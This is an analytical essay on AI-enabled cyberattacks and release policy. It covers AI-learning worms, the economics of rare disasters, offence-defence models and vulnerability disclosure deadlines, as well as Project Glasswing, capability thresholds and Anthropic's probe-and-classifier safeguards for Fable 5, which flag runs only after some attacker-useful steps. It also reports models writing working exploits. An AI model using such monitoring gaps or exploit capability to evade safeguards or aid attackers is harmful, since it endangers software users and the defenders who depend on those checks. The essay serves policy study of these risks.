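Worms may not need elite exploits. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto announced a prototype that used AI to spread across a test network without human intervention. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reports that a worm of this type could target any known flaw. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* explains that this worm can learn, whereas earlier ones could only follow their designer's instructions. Halstead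 and Righetti exclude worms that rewrite themselves after release, but acknowledge that these may become possible before AI can develop elite exploits.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have long debated how to handle estimates dominated by rare disasters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) begins with analysts who do not know the basic parameters of the risk they face. Evidence reduces their uncertainty but does not remove it, and the remaining uncertainty makes the tail fatter. In the Pareto example, an analyst might be 99% sure that the index is 1.2 and allow a 1% chance that it is 1 or lower. The mean is infinite at 1 or lower, so the analyst's overall mean is also infinite, despite the 99% confidence in 1.2.

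Weitzman's *dismal theorem* reaches a similar result through risk aversion. A dollar is worth more to people who have lost nearly everything. Suppose each further tenfold fall in income is one-thirtieth as likely as the last but makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much. Each step then adds more than three times as much as the last to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future. This expected value has no limit, so society should be willing to give up almost anything today to have slightly more after a disaster. Discounting the future usually makes distant harms look small, but it may matter less than the small chance of extreme losses.

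Nordhaus, a climate economist at Yale, agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but finds that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. The conditions concern both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk, as he explains in a later draft (Nordhaus 2010). He agrees that cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied where they do hold. The conditions can easily fail in the example above. The sum would be finite if each tenfold fall in income were 1/200 as likely as the one before, because each step would then add half as much as the last. It would also be finite if a dollar stopped gaining value below some level of poverty.

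Weitzman published a response, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, the same year. Two years later, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

### Whether a limit on damage answers Weitzman

There is a limit to the damage a worm can do. Halstead and Righetti's upper limit of $150 billion is about 0.2% of world output in 2017. A loss of that size would ruin some victims but leave average income almost unchanged, so an extra dollar would be worth about the same to society afterwards, and the dismal theorem doesn't apply. A limit on damage also makes the mean finite at every tail index. The table shows the mean loss per attack with losses capped at $150 billion and at $10 trillion, the top of the survey's range.

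| Tail index | No limit | Limit of $150 billion | Limit of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6 million | $5.5 million | $5.8 million |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $8.0 million | $9.0 million |
| 1.05 | $21 million | $10.0 million | $12.1 million |
| 1 | Infinite | $12.9 million | $17.1 million |

With losses limited to $150 billion, the highest mean is a little more than twice the lowest. Making the limit 67 times as high raises the means by no more than a third. For economic damage from worms, Nordhaus's side has the stronger argument, and a cost-benefit calculation is at least possible.

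Estimates still depend heavily on events that few records contain. At an index of 1.05 and a limit of $150 billion, nearly two-fifths of the mean comes from losses above $1 billion, which occur about once in 1,400 attacks. The limit also excludes effects on health and politics, which Halstead and Righetti do not count. They also point out that dollars understate harm to poor people. Ukraine had most of the NotPetya infections, but its losses look small in dollars because incomes there were 10 to 20 times lower than in the other countries hit. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, any limit would be far higher, and Weitzman's argument would be much harder to dismiss.

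### Choosing without agreed odds

An insurer that covers burglaries faces *risk* in the narrow sense, because it doesn't know which flats burglars will enter but has good evidence of the odds. Under *deep uncertainty*, people don't know the odds and can't agree on them. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921. Worms are closer to deep uncertainty. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 3% chance that at least one leading state would be willing to release a data-damaging worm in a given year, while the median expert in their survey estimated 35%.

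Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that can write elite exploits. Publication would bring benefits of $5 billion in the first year, an invented figure, and nobody else will release anything similar in that time. If the added chance of a major worm is the difference between the survey's two scenarios, the added harm over the year is as follows:

| Whose estimates | Added chance of a major worm | Added harm if it costs $10 billion | Added harm if it costs $150 billion |
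|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10 percentage points | $1 billion | $15 billion |
| Experts | 29 percentage points | $2.9 billion | $44 billion |

An *expected value* rule requires the developer to settle on one set of odds. With the superforecasters' estimates, publishing is worthwhile if a major worm would cost less than $50 billion on average; with the experts' estimates, the limit is $17 billion. Giving all four results equal weight gives an added harm of about $16 billion, so the developer should hold the model back. But $11 billion of that comes from the most pessimistic result, so the conclusion depends mostly on how much weight the developer gives that result.

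A *worst-case* rule avoids choosing odds by comparing the worst result of each option. In its simplest form, the rule oddly favours publishing, because a state could release a $150 billion worm either way and publishing at least brings the $5 billion benefit. The rule makes more sense when the developer compares the worst credible estimates of expected harm. The $44 billion estimate then outweighs the benefit, so the developer holds the model back. A related rule, which minimises the largest possible regret, also favours holding back, because publishing could turn out to be a $39 billion mistake and holding back a $4 billion one. Both rules depend on which estimates count as credible, so a single alarmist respondent could determine the result.

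A *precautionary* rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. If serious and irreversible harm is plausible, the developer must hold the model back until there is good evidence that it is safe. BSI Economics' *Why should economists pay attention to extreme climate change scenarios?*, a summary of Weitzman's paper, treats his theorem as a justification for precaution in general. The rule would forbid publishing the model. However, holding it back can also lead to a catastrophe if defenders miss a flaw that the model would have found and a hostile state uses that flaw in a worm. The rule would then forbid both options unless the developer asks which catastrophe is more likely, which requires the probability estimates that the rule was meant to avoid.

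The rules give more similar answers for intermediate options. A four-month head start for defenders would postpone a third of the year's benefit, or about $1.7 billion. To be worthwhile, it would have to prevent about 4% of the added harm if that harm is $44 billion, or 11% if it is $15 billion. If the added harm is only $1 billion, the delay costs more than it could save. The developer can therefore set aside much of the dispute about the tail and estimate how many flaws defenders could find and patch in four months.

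## Defenders and attackers with access to the same model

Whether a release does net harm may depend on how many flaws defenders can repair in four months. Most of the estimates so far left out what defenders gain from a model. In the earlier ransomware example, AI led to more attempts but added no harm if only 1.33% of them succeeded. Defenders using the same model might push the success rate below that, which would reduce total damage. Nobody can observe the new rate before the release, so an analyst may not know whether the release will increase or reduce harm.

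Whether attackers or defenders gain more from access to the same model depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which Garfinkel and Dafoe describe in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them.

### What each side has to do

An attacker has to find a new flaw and write one working exploit. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues put the average time to repair a known flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program (*diffing*) to see what changed and work back to the flaw. This once took days or weeks and now takes hours.

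Defenders also have advantages. A company that keeps its source code private can search it directly for flaws, while outsiders have only the finished program. The company can also scan new code before anyone else has a copy. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview use the model for such checks. Repairs also give lasting protection. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic's researchers found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. The maintainers fixed the flaw in March, and attackers can no longer use it against servers that have the update.

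The first of these advantages doesn't apply to open-source software such as OpenBSD, because attackers can read the code too. All three are of little use to an organisation that doesn't write software.

### How the balance can change with investment

Older accounts treated the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. On that view, an attacker that must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence must spend $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. They compare defence to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker goes around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

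They expect a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. More spending on both sides favours the attacker when investment is low, because the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed, but favours the defender when investment is high, because the defender eventually finds nearly every flaw. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share *p* of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker is then left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws to use.

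| Share that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

A program becomes less safe when a model raises the share of its flaws that defenders and attackers each find from 10% to 50%, but safer when the model raises both shares from 50% to 90%. An analyst can't tell which will happen without knowing how many flaws the program has in total, including those nobody has found.

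The pattern also requires defenders to keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that companies may not invest in defence, particularly those slow to adopt new technology. If a system has 100 flaws, and attackers find 90% of them while the defender still finds only 10%, attackers have 81 flaws to use.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a different mathematical model, which is less encouraging for defenders. It measures the balance with the ratio

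*R* = (∂*q*/∂*a*) / (−∂*q*/∂*d*),

where *q* is the level of insecurity, *a* is the attacker's investment in AI and *d* is the defender's. The numerator is the insecurity that the attacker's next unit of investment adds, and the denominator is the insecurity that the defender's next unit removes. When *R* is above 1, the attacker gets more from each unit. In this model, the attacker's AI also erodes existing defences. For a given level of attack, *R* therefore rises as the defender invests more, because there is more defence to erode and each new unit adds less. Defenders can still become safer overall, since *R* describes only the next unit.

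The disagreement is partly about whether defenders can find nearly every flaw. Firefox is a useful test because few programs have had so much scrutiny. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that after Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, OpenAI's researchers used a newer model to find another 81, all of high severity and previously unknown. Some of these may be in code that Mozilla has added since, but defenders do not seem to have found all of Firefox's flaws yet.

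The assumption that the two sides search independently is also doubtful when they use the same model, because they will find many of the same flaws. This leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker knows about. In the extreme case, both sides find exactly the same flaws, and the outcome depends on who acts first.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to ask which side AI favours, because the balance can mean many things, including cost, damage and difficulty. It argues that governments and developers should try to shift the balance towards defence whatever the answer. That is sensible advice for choosing between safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to release a model at all still needs to know which side it would help more.

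### Disclosure deadlines

Security researchers faced the problem of who acts first long before AI. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can publish it at once, which warns users but also alerts attackers, or tell only the company, which may then delay the fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this choice as a game in which a public body sets a protected period before disclosure, and the software vendor then decides when to release a patch. The best policy in this game is a deadline that gives the vendor enough time to write the patch but still makes it hurry.

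Suppose a vendor could patch a flaw in 6 weeks but would take 30 if nobody threatened to publish it. While the flaw is secret, the expected damage is $10,000 a week, because an attacker might discover it independently. If the flaw is public but unpatched, the damage is $200,000 a week. The second column of results repeats the calculation with rediscovery ten times as likely.

| Policy | Damage if rediscovery is rare | Damage if it is ten times as likely |
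|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Deadline of 6 weeks | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Deadline of 13 weeks | $130,000 | $1.3 million |
| Never publish | $300,000 | $3 million |

The six-week deadline is best in both columns. A 13-week deadline, roughly the industry's conventional 90 days, works well when rediscovery is rare but does slightly worse than publishing at once when rediscovery is common.

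AI is moving software from the first column towards the second. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, down from 90, with extensions for software that is hard to update. It also expects models to help write the patches. If models don't speed up the vendor in the example, a 30-day deadline would make the flaw public almost two weeks before the patch was ready.

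The example also assumes that a patch ends the danger. In *Network Security*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal examine the case in which an update protects only the people who install it and helps attackers reverse-engineer the flaw. Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for zero-days. If searching is hard, an attacker might never have found the flaw without the update. By making searches easier, AI strengthens the case for disclosing flaws quickly, but it also puts users who install updates late in more danger, whether or not flaws are disclosed quickly.

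### The Oracle's Gambit

Disclosure rules give defenders a head start on one flaw at a time. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues ask whether an AI developer could give defenders a head start on every flaw a new model can find by letting them use the model first. They model this as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses a window during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides.

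The defender and the attacker then race for 48 weeks. Each week, each of them tries one step on one flaw, and the step succeeds with a probability that depends on that player's model. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The exploit does 1 unit of damage a week at first, and this falls by about 0.11 units for each week since the patch came out, as more users install the patch. The researchers solve the game backwards from the last week to find the best play for both sides. They then look for the window that maximizes the developer's payoff, which is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

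Nobody has measured the weekly probabilities. The researchers gave test results for five models to GPT-5.1, which estimated the probabilities while playing five different security experts. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week, 26% of writing an exploit, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of testing it successfully. A step with a 31% chance takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with one week to ship the patch, gives these averages:

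| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks until exploit | Weeks until patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 12 | 10 |

On average, the defender finishes first with GPT-4o, but the attacker finishes first with the later models. Both sides become faster, but with Mythos Preview the estimated chance of writing an exploit nearly doubles, while the defender's chances rise much less. In the last row, only the defender has the new model and is ahead again, but users still need another nine weeks to install the patch.

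The full game also lets the attacker reverse-engineer patches. With two flaws, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview increases the frequency of attacks by about a quarter but barely changes the defender's total loss, which falls from 13.8 units to 13.2. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. The defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker. The best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the defender's loss by 3.5 units, or about a quarter, compared with immediate public release.

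To allow for errors in the estimated probabilities, the researchers solved the game 150 times for each new model with randomly varied values. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs. The share was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6, which improved little on its predecessor, so early access seems most useful when a model is a large advance.

The length of the window is much less certain. The best window is 24 weeks with two flaws but only 12 with one, and the calculation becomes too large beyond three, while real defenders have thousands. The result also depends on the penalty for delay, which the researchers had to choose. The game also leaves out rival developers, and open-weight models have recently matched closed ones in about four to seven months, so an open-weight rival could end a 24-week window early.

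Another assumption is *full observability*, meaning that the defender can always see how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which no real company can do. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that the benefit of early access comes from the gap in ability. Their result for a single flaw partly supports this, because early access still helps when there is nothing to prioritise. But with thousands of flaws, a defender who can't see which ones attackers are pursuing will use much of the head start fixing flaws that nobody would have exploited.

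The most important assumption may be that the defender can act on what the model finds. In the game, a better model speeds up discovery, patching and testing, and the defender's results are most sensitive to patching and testing. If Mythos Preview sped up only discovery, and patching and testing took as long as with Opus 4.6, the patch would ship after about 12 weeks, just as the attacker finished its exploit. Most of the advantage in the last row of the table would disappear.

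### Project Glasswing

The main real-world trial of giving defenders a head start began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic judged its safeguards too weak to release Mythos Preview publicly and instead gave the model to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using its models and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

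The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Few outsiders can check the partners' totals, because publishing the details would expose users who have not yet updated.

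Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, where Anthropic searches for flaws itself and reports them to maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduced the company's figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
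| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, to 4,458 in the November count. Two days after that count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, giving attackers access to a model comparable to Claude Mythos 5. Defenders had used their head start to find the 4,458 flaws but had not yet fixed them. Some may be false alarms, since 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Some of the newest reports had also been open for only days.

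Patching is limited by the number of people available to check, report and fix flaws. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce Mythos Preview's findings, and it has confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, was already spending "hours per day" on security reports in April, according to a comment quoted by Willison. Companies that repair their own code have been much faster. In the three weeks to 22 May, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that is weaker at security work than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers took several months to patch 97 of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported to them.

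VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and notes that just 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic are known to have been used in attacks. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this total differs from the higher count of 629 because the two use different definitions. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that neither total includes what partners repair privately. The low number of vulnerabilities used in attacks could mean that the flaws were unimportant or that people fixed the important ones in time.

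VulnCheck has a stronger point about quality. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings its security firms reviewed were real, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that has let open-source projects sign up since October for free reports that no person has checked. This gets findings to maintainers sooner but leaves the checking to them. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated 6 as low severity and had yet to assess the other 9.

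In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and in effect asks people to "trust us". The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not make them up afterwards. But the ledger doesn't cover the partners' 10,000 flaws, so people still have to take the programme's largest claim on trust.

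### OpenAI's programmes and differential access

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, sorts approved users by the kind of work they do. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red also allows simulated attacks, which require a model that will write exploits. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had trained to be better at security work and to refuse less of it. OpenAI's researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. Google runs a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

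Anthropic at first chose organisations for Glasswing by how many people depended on their software. It separately ran a Cyber Verification Program that relaxed some safeguards for individual security professionals. In October it merged the two into three levels of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Anthropic and OpenAI now both match access to the user, but Anthropic's results are easier to judge because it publishes how many flaws have been reported and patched. Shao's account of OpenAI's tests gives the number of exploits but not how many of the flaws have patches.

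The think tank IAPS calls this strategy *differential access*. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* describes options that get stricter as a model becomes more dangerous. It recommends that developers promote weaker abilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but selected defenders. Some defenders get access even at the strictest level, so the approach never recommends withholding a model from everybody. The results of *The Oracle's Gambit* are consistent with this, since withholding a model from both attackers and defenders also leaves no gap between them.

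### Who a head start leaves out

A programme for 200 organisations excludes nearly everyone who uses a computer. Large companies with security teams get the best tools, while a small clinic faces whatever attackers can do once the defenders' head start ends. The usual reply is that the clinic benefits indirectly, because it runs Windows, a browser and some open-source programs, and every customer can have the patch when the makers of those repair a flaw. That is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software, but their patches don't fix the clinic's own mistakes, such as a weak password or a badly configured server, or flaws in specialised software whose maker isn't in the programme. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced tools.

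At present, developers decide who those users are. A company that sells a powerful hacking tool can then sell protection against it, in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to reach $51.3 billion this year, according to Shao. Landolt and colleagues add that a developer chooses the length of the head start based on its own cost of delay, so it may be shorter than would be best for society. Immediate public release would give no head start at all, which they calculate is usually worse. That supports some restriction, but a government or an independent body could choose the recipients and the dates instead of the developer.

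Time is the hardest problem for owners who rarely update their systems. In the GovAI survey of worm risks, several respondents doubted that even four months would be long enough. A power plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a patch, and some medical devices never get one. A programme that finds more flaws can make things worse for these owners, because each published patch shows attackers a weakness that will stay open for years. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for such software, which delays publication but can't stop an attacker from finding the same flaw. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company also brought in 11 firms in October to help protect industrial systems.

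Owners who can't patch can still limit what an intruder does. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login step and detailed logs, none of which depend on a particular patch arriving in time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives this advice some mathematical support. In its model, a defender divides its budget between finding flaws early and responding faster to break-ins. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by putting all the additional money into response. This cuts the expected time that an intruder stays in the system from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and the defender's total cost by 38%, compared with a defender who can spend only on finding flaws. AI models can also help with response. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email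 account, which no software patch would have prevented.

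## Capability thresholds and the release decisions of AI companies

A developer can give defenders a head start only if it recognises before release that a model warrants one. Most leading developers now judge this using thresholds, which they set in advance so that they can't easily change them once a finished model could earn them money. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies reduced them. The companies could define these thresholds by estimated risk, a model's abilities or other factors, and the leading ones chose abilities.

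### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a rule might forbid releasing a model if doing so would raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

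Regulators of other dangerous technologies use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a single plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries with two such limits require operators who fall between them to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

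An AI company that sets a limit on the expected harm from its models would need a reliable estimate of that harm. The two published baselines for ransomware against smaller firms differ by a factor of more than 500, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which one the company used. A company with a product to sell has a reason to prefer the lower one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, work out which abilities would push harm above it, and base most decisions on those abilities, which they can test for.

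In the earlier ransomware example, AI let criminals make 15,000 attempts a year, 3% of them successful, and added $250 million of expected harm. If a company will accept no more added harm than that, it can look for the test score that corresponds to a 3% success rate and use that score as its capability threshold.

The harm can change while the model's score stays the same. If cheaper computing lets criminals make 30,000 attempts, the same model adds $700 million a year in harm. If better backups instead halve the cost of each successful attack, it adds only $125 million. The harm depends on the number of attackers, their willingness to attack and the state of society's defences, none of which a test of the model measures.

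In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly set capability thresholds without first setting a risk threshold. The companies considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but mostly ignored how likely that harm was, which can make a capability threshold too strict. They also had no common unit, such as dollars or deaths, for comparing different dangers. Without one, a company may unknowingly tolerate far more or far less expected harm from hacking than from biological weapons.

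### The companies' rules on hacking

OpenAI has a single policy, the Preparedness Framework, with High and Critical levels for hacking ability. Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy on catastrophic risks and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets its legal duties in places such as California and the European Union. Of the two, only the compliance framework has levels for hacking.

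| Framework | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical | Without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems; or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Tier 1 | Give meaningful help with known methods of attack, while still needing human input to complete large operations |
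| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Tier 2 | Carry out whole operations alone, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | None for hacking | |

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, still has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research.

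Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds to trigger stronger security and release controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Koessler and colleagues list hacking among the abilities that such frameworks covered in 2024. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which reported in February 2026 that every member's framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

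OpenAI's Critical level depends heavily on how well protected the targets are, while Anthropic's tiers depend more on how much human help the model needs. A model that could break into poorly protected networks by itself might therefore be close to Tier 2 but well short of Critical. Neither company forbids releasing a model that reaches its top level. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and Anthropic uses its tiers to decide which safeguards to build.

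Neither company sets a risk threshold for misuse in these rules. The Responsible Scaling Policy does require Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk. However, its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, summarise the results in words such as "low" and "very low", which don't show readers how much harm would be too much.

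### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Tests then showed that, with little human guidance, it could find zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and write exploits for them. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected partners.

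Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Five days before the announcement, it had also amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even if no rule required it.

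Anthropic relied mainly on tests with real software because most of the standard tests were too easy for the model. It solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that the company used, on every attempt. Given a set of crashes in an old version of Firefox, it reliably identified which flaws were easiest to exploit and used four of them to run its own code, while Claude Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

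An external tester found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulated industrial network. The model also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs. These results understated what the model could do with more effort or computing power. By June, AISI had seen it complete an attack on a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

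The main benefit that Anthropic weighed was a head start for defenders. It also expected to learn how to build safeguards for later models. It let the partners work without automatic blocking but monitored three kinds of request:

- *Prohibited* requests, such as those for computer worms, which are very rarely harmless.
- *High-risk dual-use* requests, such as those for exploits, which have some harmless uses but could lead to significant damage.
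- *Dual-use* requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, which are often harmless.

These categories are a rough substitute for an estimate of the harm from future misuse, because they are based on weighing how often a request is harmless against how much damage it could do.

Neither Anthropic's account of the decision nor its chapter on cybersecurity estimates the harm that a public release would have caused. The system card mentions $1 billion in damage only as part of a legal definition of catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues published their estimate of $67.9 billion a year for public access more than three months later.

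The decision is weak evidence of how much harm Anthropic expected. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Mythos had become a focal point for the company as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A model too dangerous to release can impress investors, so Anthropic may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for its decision.

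### Splitting one model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two months later, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved defenders. The *System Card* (2026) for both versions places the model in Tier 1, the lower of the company's two levels for hacking, but says Anthropic chose extra safeguards because the model's test results were so strong.

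In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's strongest public model. AISI found Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Neither model completed Doing Life, a new simulated network with some basic protection, such as antivirus software on every machine. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside.

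No defenders responded to the attacks on Doing Life, so that test could not show whether the model would keep its access while people tried to remove it. The definition of Tier 2 includes that ability, so the Tier 1 rating is partly a matter of judgement.

Fable 5's safeguards screen all traffic with a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. In tests on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flags came after an average of 27 steps out of a possible 300, so the model may already have done some useful work for an attacker by then.

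Blocked requests to Fable 5 usually go to Opus 4.8 instead, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. This estimate of added harm doesn't require a dollar figure. If the safeguards work and Opus 4.8 is already public, releasing Fable 5 adds almost no harm from hacking.

The conclusion depends on safeguards that Anthropic calls extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. It also depends on using Opus 4.8 as the baseline. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic instead uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023, so small additions that accumulate over several releases also count.

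Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), emphasises benefits in software engineering, research and other work. The company wrote that it had made the safeguards strict to release the model "both safely and quickly". It reported the share of sessions the safeguards affected, but gave no figure for how much misuse they would prevent.

Some users complained about Fable 5's strict filters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that unrestricted Mythos was never an option, and that without the filters users would have had Opus in all their sessions instead of about 5% of them. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 over releasing nothing, but it does not show that the filters had to be so broad. Thezvi also wants Anthropic to reduce the share of affected sessions.

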